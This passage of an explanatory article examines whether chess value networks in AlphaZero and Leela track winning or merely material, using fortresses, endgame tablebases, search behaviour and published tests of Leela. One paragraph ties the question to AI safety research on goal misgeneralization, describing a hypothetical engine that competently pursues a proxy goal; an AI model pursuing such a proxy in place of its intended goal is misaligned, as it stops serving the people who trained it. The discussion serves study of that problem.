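# Fortress positions and endgame tablebases as tests of whether chess value networks track winning

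## Fortresses, tablebases and value networks

Chess programs, called engines, have been stronger than the best human players since around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Since the late 2010s, the strongest engines have used neural networks to judge positions. A value network is a neural network, or part of one, that estimates the result of the game from a single position, before the engine looks ahead.

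Nobody can check most of these estimates because chess is unsolved, but endgame tablebases and fortresses provide exceptions. An endgame tablebase is a computed table that gives the exact result, under best play, of every position with a given small set of pieces. A fortress is a position in which the side with less material holds a draw because the opponent cannot make progress, and its true result is often beyond doubt. Fortresses also help show whether a value network has learned to track winning or only material. The side with more material wins most games, so a network that tracks material usually gives much the same estimates as one that tracks winning, but in a fortress their estimates differ.

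### A fortress in the corner

Chess players conventionally value a pawn at roughly one point, a knight or bishop at three, a rook at five and a queen at nine. In one position, White has a king on c6, a bishop on e3 and a pawn on a5, while Black has only a king on a8. White is four points ahead, and would win if the pawn reached a8 and became a queen.

The pawn never reaches a8. That square is light, and the bishop on e3 moves only on dark squares, so the bishop can never attack the corner. Black moves the king between a8 and whichever neighbouring square is free. If White puts the king on b6, covering a7 and b7, and covers b8 with the bishop, the black king on a8 has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. Pushing the pawn to a7 with the white king on b6 also leads to stalemate.

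Chess players call this the wrong rook's pawn (a rook's pawn is one on the a- or h-file) and have known about it since at least 1623. It is useful here because placing White's bishop on d3 instead of e3, so that it moves on the light squares, turns the draw into a win. The material count is four to nothing in both positions, so any rule based only on the count must be wrong about at least one of them.

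Fortresses also occur with many more pieces on the board, typically when locked pawns leave the stronger side's queen or rooks with nowhere to break in. Engines had trouble with such positions long before they used neural networks. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 online game between the engine Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. After 174 moves, Rybka was ahead in material in a completely closed position. It made a bad move to avoid a draw by repetition and eventually lost. The mistake is easy to explain in an engine of that generation, because programmers wrote piece values into the evaluation by hand. Nobody wrote piece values into the networks that came later, so the same mistake is harder to explain in one of them.

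### What a tablebase returns

In perfect play, each side always chooses a move leading to the best result it can force, whatever the opponent does. A position's perfect-play result, written V*, is the result when both sides play this way, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A tablebase returns V* for a given position, and usually a distance as well. Haque (2021) lists the common distances in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis that tests an engine against tablebases. Depth to mate counts the single moves by either side until checkmate, and depth to zeroing counts those until the next capture or pawn move. Programmers compute the tables backwards from checkmate, and the public ones cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings.

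Tablebases are sorted by ending, and each ending has a short code that lists the pieces, with White's in capitals. KQkr is king and queen against king and rook, and KQRkq is king, queen and rook against king and queen. The corner fortress above is in KBPk, which covers every position with a king, bishop and pawn against a bare king. Most of those positions are wins. Positions in the same ending have the same material but can have different results. This makes them useful for testing, because whatever separates wins from draws within an ending must be something other than the piece count.

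The fifty-move rule complicates the idea that tablebases give exact values. A player can claim a draw when the half-move counter, which counts single moves since the last capture or pawn move, reaches 100 (fifty moves by each side). Most won endings finish well within this limit, but some take longer, and the tablebase result for those depends on whether the table takes the rule into account. The same arrangement of pieces can also be a win with the counter at 0 and a draw with the counter at 98. A fair test therefore has to fix the counter as well as the pieces, particularly because the networks receive the counter as part of their input.

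A lopsided draw is a position where V* is 0 and the material difference is large. The term covers every fortress with a large material gap, but also many positions that the defender can hold only by finding one precise move after another.

### How AlphaZero and Leela train a network

AlphaZero is an engine that the company DeepMind announced in 2017. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, is an open-source project in which volunteers set out to reproduce it, contributing their own computers to the work. Both start with a network that knows nothing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as a function of the position s with two outputs:

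(p, v) = f(s)

The first output, p, is the policy, which gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, is the value estimate, a number between -1 and +1. The input holds the current position and the seven before it, along with castling rights, repetitions and the half-move counter, but no piece values.

Training goes round in a loop. The engine plays a game against itself, choosing each move with a search that the network guides. At the end the rules of chess give the final result z, which is +1, 0 or -1. (Games that run past a maximum length count as draws.) Every position from the game then becomes a training example, labelled with z and with the move probabilities, pi, that the search arrived at. The program adjusts the network to reduce the loss

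(z - v)^2 - pi · log p + a small penalty on large weights

and plays more games with the improved network. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the result of the game. The second pulls the policy towards the moves that search preferred. AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours on several thousand specialised chips and used 44 million games. The result was very strong: in the later journal version, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Whatever goes wrong in fortresses, it is not that the engine is bad at chess.

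Suppose the training games pass through a certain kind of position many times, and the player to move wins some of them, draws others and loses the rest. The squared term in the loss is then smallest, on average, when v is the mean of those results, which is the share of wins minus the share of losses. Silver and colleagues describe v as an estimate of the expected outcome. The value network therefore learns an average over games that the engine actually played, and the loss contains no term for what perfect players would have done.

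A mean also loses information. A value of +0.45 could describe a position with 45% wins and 55% draws, or a very different one with 72.5% wins and 27.5% losses. Leela's developers addressed this in version 0.21 of February 2019 by replacing the single expected score with separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, known as the win-draw-loss output, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). In an example from Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), the three numbers are 395, 324 and 281 per thousand, which gives an expected score of 0.395 - 0.281, or about +0.11. The newer output is clearly better for testing networks on fortresses, since a network that recognises one should put nearly all its probability on the draw. However, the three numbers still come from training on game results, so they only give more detail about the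 same target.

### How search uses the estimates, and how they mislead it

An engine rarely plays on its network's first impression. Search means looking ahead through possible moves, and engines differ in how they do it. One can switch it off and always play the move with the highest policy probability, which goes by the name of "raw policy" play. This costs a great deal of strength: about 1,000 points on the Elo rating scale for AlphaZero, according to Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*. (A gap of 400 points already makes the stronger player about a ten-to-one favourite.)

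AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, and the amount of it is counted in simulations. AlphaZero used 800 per move during training. For every move it has considered, the search keeps the number of visits N, the sum W of the value estimates found beyond that move, and their average Q = W/N. One simulation runs as follows:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the search follows the move with the highest Q + U, and does the same again at each position it comes to. U is a bonus that is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits so far, and it shrinks as the visits mount up.
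2. On arriving at a position it has not yet examined, it runs the network there and obtains p and v.
3. It adds v to W, and 1 to N, for every move on the path that led there.

When the simulations run out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The search rates each move by averaging the value estimates of the positions it explored after that move. Where a line reaches the end of the game, it uses the actual result instead of an estimate.

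Silver and colleagues consider the averaging a strength because a neural network's scattered errors "tend to cancel out" over a large tree. This is true when the errors are independent. For example, if single estimates are typically off by 0.3 in either direction, the average of 400 of them is typically off by 0.3/√400, or 0.015.

But errors about a fortress are unlikely to be independent. The positions inside one have the same pieces and locked structure and differ only by king or bishop moves, so a network that overrates one will probably overrate the next. Suppose White has two moves. The first keeps a win, and the network values the positions after it at +0.5. The second lets Black into a fortress, and the network values those positions at +0.6, although their true value is 0. After 800 simulations, the search's average for the second move will still be about +0.6, so it will choose that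 move even if the policy initially favoured the winning one. Haque reports that this happens in endings where tablebases give the correct result, and that search does worse than no search when the value error is consistently large throughout a part of the tree.

A few hundred simulations, spread over many branches, will hardly ever go deep enough to reach a draw by repetition or by the half-move counter. Such a draw scores exactly 0, so reaching it could in principle correct the search. But the stronger side usually has many ways to avoid repeating, and the counter may be almost a hundred single moves from its limit.

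Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best move and skips any branch that provably cannot affect the choice. A move's score is therefore the evaluation of one position at the end of one line, with no averaging. The amount of search is counted in nodes, meaning positions visited. The version that AlphaZero beat had no neural network. It added up handcrafted features, such as piece values, using weights tuned by its programmers, and it examined about 60 million positions a second against AlphaZero's 60,000. Stockfish's developers have since added a small neural network that runs fast on an ordinary processor and has a different training target from AlphaZero's. In 2022, Klein described alpha-beta search with such simpler networks as the state of the art, able to beat Leela on a home computer. Silver and colleagues argue that alpha-beta is more exposed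 to a faulty evaluation because it carries the biggest errors to the top of the tree, whereas averaging dilutes them. This seems right for isolated errors, but averaging gives no protection when every position in a fortress carries the same error.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

When a network gives +0.45 in a position that the tablebase calls a draw, it is natural to say that the network is wrong by 0.45. Whether it is depends on what it was estimating, and three numbers need to be kept apart:

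- **V\*** is the perfect-play result. In a tablebase position it is known, and it is always +1, 0 or -1.
- **V^pi** is the self-play result, the average result when the engine plays both sides from the position. (The pi stands for the engine's way of choosing moves.) It can be any number between -1 and +1.
- **v** is the value estimate, the network's output for the position before any search.

Training pushes v towards V^pi. It pushes v towards V* only so far as the engine's own play comes close to perfect.

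To see how far apart the two can be, take a drawn position in which the defender has to survive 30 critical moments. At each one a single move holds the draw and all others lose; chess players call these only-moves. Suppose that the engine finds each only-move with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and that after any slip the attacker wins without fail. The defender then holds the draw with probability 0.98^30, which is about 55%, and loses the other 45% of the time. The self-play result for the attacker is

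V^pi = 0.45 × (+1) + 0.55 × 0 = +0.45

while the tablebase gives V* = 0. A value estimate of +0.45 is exactly right about the games that the engine plays, and well off about the position.

The training loss is also lower at v = 0.45 than at v = 0, the correct value under perfect play. The average squared error over these games is about 0.25 at v = 0.45 and about 0.45 at v = 0, so training would move a network that output 0 away from the correct value.

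The gap depends heavily on how reliable the defence is:

| Chance of finding each only-move | Draw held through 30 of them | V^pi for the attacker | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | +0.96 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 55% | +0.45 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 74% | +0.26 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 97% | +0.03 | 0 |

Training games include deliberate randomness, which can explain a success rate as low as 98% in an engine this strong. Silver and colleagues describe a 2017 version of AlphaZero that chose its training moves at random, in proportion to the visits each had received in the search, to vary its play. A defender whose search gave 98% of its visits to the only-move would play that move 98% of the time. In the version that Zahavy and colleagues describe, the engine always plays the most visited move after the first 30 moves of the game, so from then on the same defender would hold the draw every time. V^pi therefore depends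 on the training set-up as well as the position, and it can differ between two engines with equally good networks.

These reasons don't justify a high estimate in the corner fortress at the start of this section. Black needs to do little more there than keep stepping back to a8. Any competent engine should hold that draw nearly every time, so V^pi should also be close to 0, and a network that gave White +0.45 would be wrong by both standards. Static fortresses are therefore better evidence of what a network has learned than lopsided draws in general. In an unclear case, one can let the engine play both sides from the position and count the results. If the attacker keeps winning, the estimate may be a fair forecast of flawed play, but if the games are all drawn and v stays high, the estimate is wrong even as a forecast of the engine's own games.

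Three explanations are possible for a wrong estimate in the experiments that follow. The first, the material proxy, is that the value estimate follows material even when material does not match the result. The second is that the network has learned its training target well, but the target, the result of imperfect self-play, differs from the result of perfect play. The third is that the training games contained too few positions of the kind being tested for the network to learn that they are exceptions. Zahavy and colleagues give a general reason to take the third seriously: chess is too large for an engine to find optimal play by trial and error, so it settles on one near-optimal way of playing, which may generalise poorly to situations it did not meet in training.

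These explanations can overlap. A network that had seen few fortresses might well evaluate them by something like a piece count, in which case the material proxy and the lack of experience would both help explain its estimates. The distinction matters most to AI safety researchers studying goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An engine that skilfully gathered and guarded material while failing to take a win would be a candidate, but not one whose estimates correctly forecast its own imperfect defence, even if they differed greatly from the tablebase.

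## How it is known that a fortress is a draw

All three explanations start from a wrong estimate, and showing that an estimate is wrong requires knowing the true result. Tablebases give the true result for positions with up to seven pieces. For positions with more pieces, the claim that a fortress is a draw usually rests on analysis by strong players, who have been wrong about some famous fortresses.

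### Working backward from checkmate

The program that builds a tablebase doesn't look ahead from a position. It starts where the game is over and fills in the other results backward, as Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, explain. (They used the finished tables to study mistakes by human players.) For a single ending, the program works as follows:

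1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. King and queen against king has roughly 37,000 arrangements, if rotations and reflections of the board count only once.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
3. It marks a position as won if the side to move has at least one move to a position marked lost.
4. It marks a position as lost if the side to move has legal moves and all of them lead to positions marked won.
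5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a round adds no new marks. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and it is Black's turn. Black can only move to b8, where the queen mates on b7, or to d8, where it mates on d7. The program marks both of those positions as won for White, and in the next step it marks the original one as lost for Black. If the white king is on c5 instead and it is White's turn, moving to c6 reaches that lost position, so the program marks the position with the king on c5 as won. The program repeats these steps until it has marked every position from which either side can force mate.

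The program counts a position as a draw if it is left over after all the forced wins have been found, so it doesn't need to search for fortresses. In the corner fortress with the wrong rook's pawn, it finds no forced line to mate, and it uses no rule about the colour of squares. The result is very reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding why the defence holds.

A capture or promotion turns one ending into another, so the program needs the tables for those other endings first, and there can be many of them. In *Op1*, the free chess website Lichess gives the example of KRPPPkrp, which requires 175 other eight-piece endings because each pawn may become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Allowing promotion only to queens would cut the number to 8 but make some results wrong. Tablebases leave out castling, which hardly ever matters with so few pieces.

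Besides depth to mate and depth to zeroing, some tables use depth to conversion, the distance to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. (From here on, lengths are in full moves, one turn by each side, unless given in single moves.) The best move can depend on the measure used. If a queen can either take an undefended rook at once or force mate in two, taking the rook is best by depth to conversion, even if mate then takes three more moves.

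Draws have no distance, so to tell a static fortress from a draw that depends on only-moves, a tester can look up the result of every legal move and count those that turn the draw into a loss. Anderson and colleagues used this count to measure how difficult a position was for people. In 24.6 million positions from three-minute online games and 880,000 from games between top players, mistakes generally became more frequent as the number of losing or otherwise result-changing moves rose. For an engine, the count roughly indicates how far the self-play result might differ from the perfect-play result.

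### Complete to seven pieces, partial at eight

Tables for all endings with up to seven pieces have been public since August 2018. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo, a contributor to Stockfish testing, generated the seven-piece set using software by Ronald de Man and machines that included one with 384 processor threads and over a terabyte of memory. The tables cover about 4.2 × 10^14 positions and take up around 18 terabytes. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many.

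Nobody has a full eight-piece tablebase, but in February 2026 Lichess put online a large part of one, computed by Marc Bourzutschky. This part, called op1, covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until a capture happens, so any move without a capture leads to another op1 position. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position, whose result is already known. Op1 can therefore be computed without the rest of the eight-piece endings.

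Op1 contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach, since a game starts with eight pairs of opposing pawns and one pair often survives. It leaves out endings where one side has only a single pawn. Op1 is useful for studying fortresses because they often depend on pawns that block each other.

A position can be drawn with perfect play and still be hard to defend. *Tablebase revelations* (2026), an article on Irish chess, gives an example in an early use of op1. It examines a rook ending from 1980 in which Anthony McCarthy was two pawns down against Louis Roos. The position was a draw according to the tablebase, but three moves later only three of McCarthy's moves kept the draw, and he chose another. Roos missed the only winning reply, but McCarthy went wrong again at move 54 and lost. Both were strong players and both made mistakes,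 so a forecast that favoured White would have been quite reasonable even though the perfect-play result was 0.

In May 2026, de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, announced a program that can in principle build the remaining eight-piece tablebases on ordinary hardware. His first two tables were six knights against a bare king and four knights against two rooks, and five knights against a queen soon followed. He estimates that the complete set of 2,520 eight-piece endings will take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and he doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030. In the same discussion, Koistinen (2026) hoped to compute the set in about three years with 150 large hard disks, but de Man thought this far too optimistic and estimated that a single machine like his own would need many decades.

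### Famous fortresses, checked

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a lone knight against two bishops. The knight stands one square diagonally in from a corner, such as on b7, with its king beside it. Chess books listed this as a draw for more than a century. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the whole ending, KBBkn, and found that the bishops generally win. Black can hold the set-up for a while but eventually has to leave it. White can need up to 66 moves to win the knight and up to 78 to give mate.

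An engine that gave White a large advantage there would have been right, at least if the fifty-move rule is ignored, but it would have failed any test based on books from before 1983. A list of fortresses from human sources may contain similar mistakes, so it is better to test on tablebase positions where possible.

Tablebases confirm that a well-known defence with a rook and pawn draws against a queen. Suppose Black has a pawn on e7, a rook on d6 and a king on d7, which leaves White three points ahead. The pawn protects both d6 and f6, so the rook can go back and forth between them, and the white king can't cross the rook's rank to help the queen. When the queen gives check, the black king steps to another square beside the pawn, or the rook blocks, so White can't make progress.

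The defence works only if the pawn is still on its starting square and protected by its king, and the white king is on the far side of the rook. It fails with a pawn on the a- or h-file, because that pawn protects only one square on the rook's rank and leaves the rook nowhere safe to move.

Small differences matter in positions of this kind. In a 1959 game against Ferriz, the American master Norman Whitaker gave up a rook for a knight to reach a similar defence with a rook against a queen, and announced that the game was a draw. He reasoned that the queen couldn't mate alone and that Black's king and pawn couldn't get near enough to help. The general idea was sound, but the tablebase gives Black a forced win in 19 moves, because Whitaker's rook was unprotected at that moment and a queen check on c7 exploits this. Every other move by Black would have allowed a draw.

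In 1763 the Italian writer Giambattista Lolli found an arrangement of king and two bishops that draws against a queen, and tablebases confirm it. If the defender can't reach that arrangement, the queen wins, but it can take as many as 71 moves to mate or to win a bishop.

### Wins that the fifty-move rule cancels

A win that needs 71 moves without a capture or pawn move is only a draw under the fifty-move rule, and players call it a cursed win. The most extreme example in op1 is a win in 584 moves, which *Tablebase revelations* describes as purely of theoretical interest.

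In 1988 the international chess federation, FIDE, allowed 75 moves for several endings in which computers had found long wins, including KBBkn and KQkbb. In 1992 it restored the 50-move limit for all endings. Since 2014 the federation for correspondence chess (games by post or online message) has let players claim a win from a tablebase regardless of the limit, so the same position can be a win in correspondence chess and a draw under FIDE rules.

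De Man's software produces tables that take the fifty-move rule into account. They divide results into wins, cursed wins (which the rule turns into draws), draws, losses that the rule turns into draws, and losses. They also store the depth to zeroing, which shows how soon the half-move counter will restart. Op1 instead stores depth to conversion, which ignores the fact that pawn moves restart the counter. That depth alone isn't enough to determine whether a long win survives the rule, so Lichess marks such results as uncertain.

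AlphaZero and Leela train on games played under the fifty-move rule, so it is fair to compare their evaluations with the result under that rule, usually with the move counter at 0. Otherwise, a network that correctly evaluated a cursed win (a win that the rule turns into a draw) as a draw would appear to have missed a win. With the counter at 0, applying the rule makes no difference in endings with up to four pieces, because no forced mate takes as many as 100 single moves. It begins to matter with five pieces, most of all in endings like two bishops against a knight (KBBkn).

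Anderson and colleagues ignored the fifty-move rule because it had almost no effect on their results. This is reasonable for positions from real games, where very long wins are rare. Ignoring the rule is harder to justify in a test that covers every position in an ending, because rare positions then count as much as common ones.

### When there are too many pieces

Many of the most striking fortresses have ten or more pieces, and these are proved to be draws by argument rather than by tablebase. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai, Hazai was close to losing and moved his queen to a square where a knight could take it. Petrosian took it, Hazai recaptured with a pawn, and a few moves later the pawns had locked the whole board. Petrosian, playing White, had a queen against a bishop but could not break through.

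To show that such a position is a draw, an analyst has to go through everything the stronger side might try. White could not open a file with a pawn move or bring the king through. Sacrificing the queen for a pawn achieved nothing while the black king stayed near the centre. Black always had a harmless move, so White could not force a mistake by waiting. The players agreed to a draw after six more moves. The argument is convincing here because White had so few options, but it depends on a complete list of them, and Whitaker's list missed one check. The draws in the Penrose positions, which Zahavy and colleagues gave to AlphaZero, also rest on argument and not on a tablebase.

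Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, looked for evidence of fortresses in the engines' own evaluations. All the leading engines of the time made Petrosian's mistake and took the queen. The engine Rybka then gave White an advantage of between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every search depth from 2 to 20 plies (a ply is one move by one side). That advantage was badly wrong, but its failure to grow with depth suggested a fortress. In a won position, deeper search should find captures, promotions or mates that raise the evaluation. In a fortress, it finds no way to make progress, so the evaluation stays about the same.

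Rybka and Houdini 1.5a, two of the strongest engines of the day, were tested on 12 positions that the trainer Mark Dvoretsky had classed as fortresses in his endgame manual. In all 12, both engines' evaluations became practically constant from some depth on, although Houdini's still varied slightly. The engines also often gave several moves the same score. In one elementary fortress, Rybka's five best moves had nearly equal scores from a depth of 9 plies.

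For contrast, Guid and Bratko took a position that looks like a fortress but isn't. White wins by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns, starting with the pawn move g4. At shallow depths Rybka scored this move below its alternatives, but the score kept rising with depth, and at 17 plies the move became the engine's first choice. The evaluations of Black's two best replies also kept rising. When an engine seems stuck, Guid and Bratko suggest looking for a move whose evaluation improves with depth, even if it starts out lower than the rest.

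A flat evaluation shows only that the engine can't find any progress within its search, so the position may still be won. In the paper, Rybka found the winning pawn move only when it had to calculate an exact score for every legal move. Under its normal settings, it didn't recommend the move even at 30 plies, and the evaluations of its preferred moves stayed flat up to 20 plies. Someone relying on those evaluations would have mistaken a won position for a fortress.

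An older version, Rybka 2.1c, gave flat evaluations even in king and rook against king, one of the simplest wins in chess. At search depths of 4 plies or more, it scored every winning position at 4.92. The flat score also harmed its play. In 100 games against a perfect defender, starting 16 moves from mate, it failed to win 19 when searching 10 plies deep. When it searched only 2 plies deep, its evaluations still rose as the game went on, and it won every game from randomly chosen positions. Later versions did not have this fault, but it shows that flat evaluations can come from how a program calculates its scores as well as from the position.

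The method detected all twelve fortresses, which is a good result, but the paper has no comparable set of ordinary wins, so it doesn't show how often the method raises a false alarm. Its evidence for how evaluations behave in won positions comes mainly from Guid's earlier research and the g4 example. It also doesn't define exactly what counts as "practically" constant. The paper calls for a statistically significant set of test positions. For now, a flat evaluation is a reason to examine a position more closely. It also suggests that an engine's search can contain evidence of a fortress that the evaluation itself misses completely.

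### Checking an engine against itself

Another approach doesn't need the true result at all. It uses pairs of positions that must have the same result, whatever that is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran four checks of this kind on Leela:

- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
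- **Position mirroring.** White and Black exchange positions, and the turn to move changes with them.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the result is the same before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** If Leela's chosen move really is the best, the result is the same after it.

The check for board transformations used 200,000 random positions without pawns in which both sides had the same four pieces, and compared seven rotations and reflections of each. The other checks used 400,000 positions from a database of games. Leela searched 400 nodes per position before giving an evaluation between -1 and +1, so the evaluations reflect the search as well as the network's value estimates. The table gives the share of cases in which the evaluations differed by more than a certain amount.

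| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela was consistent nearly all the time, but in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), turning the board around changed its evaluation by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale. (The figures for transformations are somewhat inflated compared with the others because they use the largest difference among several versions of the same board.) In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. The move allowed White to mate, so Leela's estimate fell to 0% once it was played.

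A large difference proves that something is wrong by simple arithmetic. Let r be the true result of both positions, and let a and b be the engine's evaluations. Then

|a - r| + |b - r| ≥ |a - b|

so the two errors together are at least as large as the difference, and one of them must be at least half of it. But the inequality holds for any r, so it can't show which evaluation is at fault. If Leela gives +0.9 to one board and 0 to its reflection, the first is far off if the position is a draw, and the second is far off if it is a win. Only an outside source such as a tablebase can decide between them.

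The true result here means the result under perfect play. Leela's self-play result might differ slightly between a board and its reflection, since the network may not play both in the same way. But when a move is forced, the self-play result must be the same before and after it, so a large difference between the network's evaluations is an error even as a forecast of its own games.

The checks provide little evidence about whether Leela follows material. Rotating a board leaves the same pieces on it, so a program that only added up piece values would pass that check and still misjudge every fortress. For the same reason, counting material alone can't produce different evaluations for two rotations of a board. Lack of experience is a more natural explanation for such differences, because positions with so many pieces and no pawns rarely arise in games.

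An eightfold increase in search, from 400 nodes to 3,200, cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. At 1,600 nodes, the difference was above 0.5 in 0.05% of random boards and in 0.2% to 0.5% of boards that an optimising program had selected to find failures. Fluri and colleagues found similar failures in Stockfish, both with its neural network and with its older handcrafted evaluation, but the two engines' scales are too different to compare the sizes of the failures directly.

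These results come from old engines. Rybka 2.1c was the top-rated program in 2006, Rybka and Houdini 1.5a were among the leading programs in 2011, and the tests of Leela and Stockfish date from 2023 at the latest. No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with newer versions. Guid and Bratko's experiment would be easy to repeat with Stockfish, which still reports an evaluation at each search depth. Testing Leela would require a different measure, such as the evaluation after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations, and nobody has shown that this evaluation would level off in the same way.

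## Leela Chess Zero tested on three- and four-piece endings

Endings with only three or four pieces have few enough positions that an engine can be tested on every one. In 2021, Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller at the University of Alberta tested Leela this way on more than 20 million positions, and also on a sample from one five-piece ending. Leela's moves were nearly always right, and its mistakes were generally more frequent where the result was unusual for the ending. A network that followed material would make mistakes like these, but so would one trained on too few exceptions.

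### The positions and the engine

For each position Leela chose one move, and the tablebase gave the result with perfect play before and after it. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that won slowly still counted as correct. The researchers left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse.

The test used Leela version 0.27 with two network snapshots from a training run called T60. The strong snapshot was the best from that run up to 2 May 2021, with a rating of 3062 on a scale based on self-play. The weak one was rated 1717 and had been updated only 60 times after starting from random play. It was also a somewhat smaller network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

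Each network chose its moves by raw policy (0 simulations) and then with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Leela used 800 per move in its training games. Haque switched off a feature AlphaZero doesn't have, which drops unpromising moves early, and ran the search on a single processor thread so that repeated tests would give the same move.

The researchers listed the positions using a method from Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* (2025), which counts equivalent positions, such as reflections, only once. That still leaves about 125 million positions with four pieces, and the researchers didn't test all of them. Running all four settings on KQkq alone took 30 days.

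Their selection had three steps:

1. From the three-piece endings they kept KPk, KQk and KRk. A lone bishop or knight can never force mate, so KBk and KNk contain only draws.
2. From the four-piece endings they kept those with two pieces on each side in which both sides win a fair share of positions. This left KQkq, KQkr, KRkr, KPkp, KPkq and KPkr.
3. Within each ending they kept only positions where the legal moves lead to at least two different results, so that the engine had something to get wrong.

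After filtering, about 20.6 million four-piece positions remained. The thesis adds a random 1% sample of the five-piece ending KQRkq, which is difficult for people. The same filtering left 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws in that sample.

### Few mistakes, and fewer with search

The weak network's raw policy went wrong in about 10% of the four-piece positions, and the strong network's in 0.23%. Search removed most of the remaining mistakes. These are the strong network's average error rates:

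| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (KQRkq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw policy) | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With three pieces, the raw policy made only five mistakes, all in KPk (king and pawn against king), and 400 simulations corrected them. With four pieces, the number of mistakes fell from 47,581 under raw policy to 714 with 400 simulations and 89 with 1,600. Of those 89, 52 were in KPkp, where each side has a king and a pawn. Search couldn't fully make up for a weak network. With 1,600 simulations, the weak network still made mistakes in 0.39% of four-piece positions, a higher rate than the strong network's without search.

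The error rate rises about 25-fold from three pieces to four and another eightfold from four to five. Extending this trend to six or seven pieces would be risky because the five-piece figure comes from one ending, which the researchers chose partly for its difficulty. Error rates also differ greatly among endings with the same number of pieces. The raw policy erred in 0.01% of positions in KRkr and 0.44% in KPkp, a proportionally larger gap than that between the four- and five-piece averages.

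### Where draws were harder than wins

In KQkr, a queen faces a rook and nearly always wins. Draws make up about 3.5% of all KQkr positions, and about 5% of those tested, because the test left out lost positions. Leela's raw policy made mistakes in 2.01% of these draws but in only 0.15% of the wins, so the draws account for roughly 43% of its mistakes in KQkr. The table also shows the raw policy's error rates in the other endings. The shares of draws in the four-piece rows are calculated from the published totals and error rates.

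| Ending | Draws among tested positions | Error rate in wins | Error rate in draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQkr | 5% | 0.15% | 2.01% |
| KPkq | 14% | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| KQRkq | 18% | 1.14% | 5.19% |
| KPkr | 18% | 0.20% | 0.41% |
| KPkp | 32% | 0.44% | 0.45% |
| KQkq | 55% | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| KRkr | 68% | 0.02% | 0.004% |

The published rows for KPkr and KPkq can't be right, so the rows here differ from them. The conference paper by Haque and colleagues gives an error rate of 0.411% in won KPkr positions with 400 simulations, twice the rate for raw policy. That would mean thousands of mistakes, but the paper reports only 196 in the whole ending. The eight numbers in that row seem to be in the wrong order. If they are read as the error rate in wins followed by the error rate in draws for each amount of search, they match the published totals for all four settings, and 0.411% is the raw policy's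 error rate in draws. The numbers in the KPkq row are in the right order but are a hundred times too small to match the totals.

The correction changes one of the study's conclusions. In the printed numbers, wins were far harder than draws in KPkr, and Haque concludes that wins were harder in most cases. In the corrected numbers, wins were clearly harder for the raw policy only in KQkq and KRkr. Draws were harder in KPkr, KPkq, KQkr and the five-piece sample, and there was almost no difference in KPkp.

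In every row of the table, the error rate is higher for whichever result is less common. Draws are the exception in KQkr and the wins are the exception in KRkr, and that is where Leela went wrong more often. (The five mistakes in KPk don't fit, since they were all in wins, the more common result there.)

The material proxy could explain this. A mistake in a drawn position is always a move that loses, so in KQkr and KQRkq the side with less material presumably made most of them. If the value network rates a rook against a queen as lost regardless of the position, it will give about the same value to the positions after a drawing move and after a losing move. Those values give search no basis for preferring the drawing move, and the policy, which learns from search, won't learn to prefer it either. In KQkq and KRkr the material is level, so a network that followed material would rate the position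 as a draw and might miss a win.

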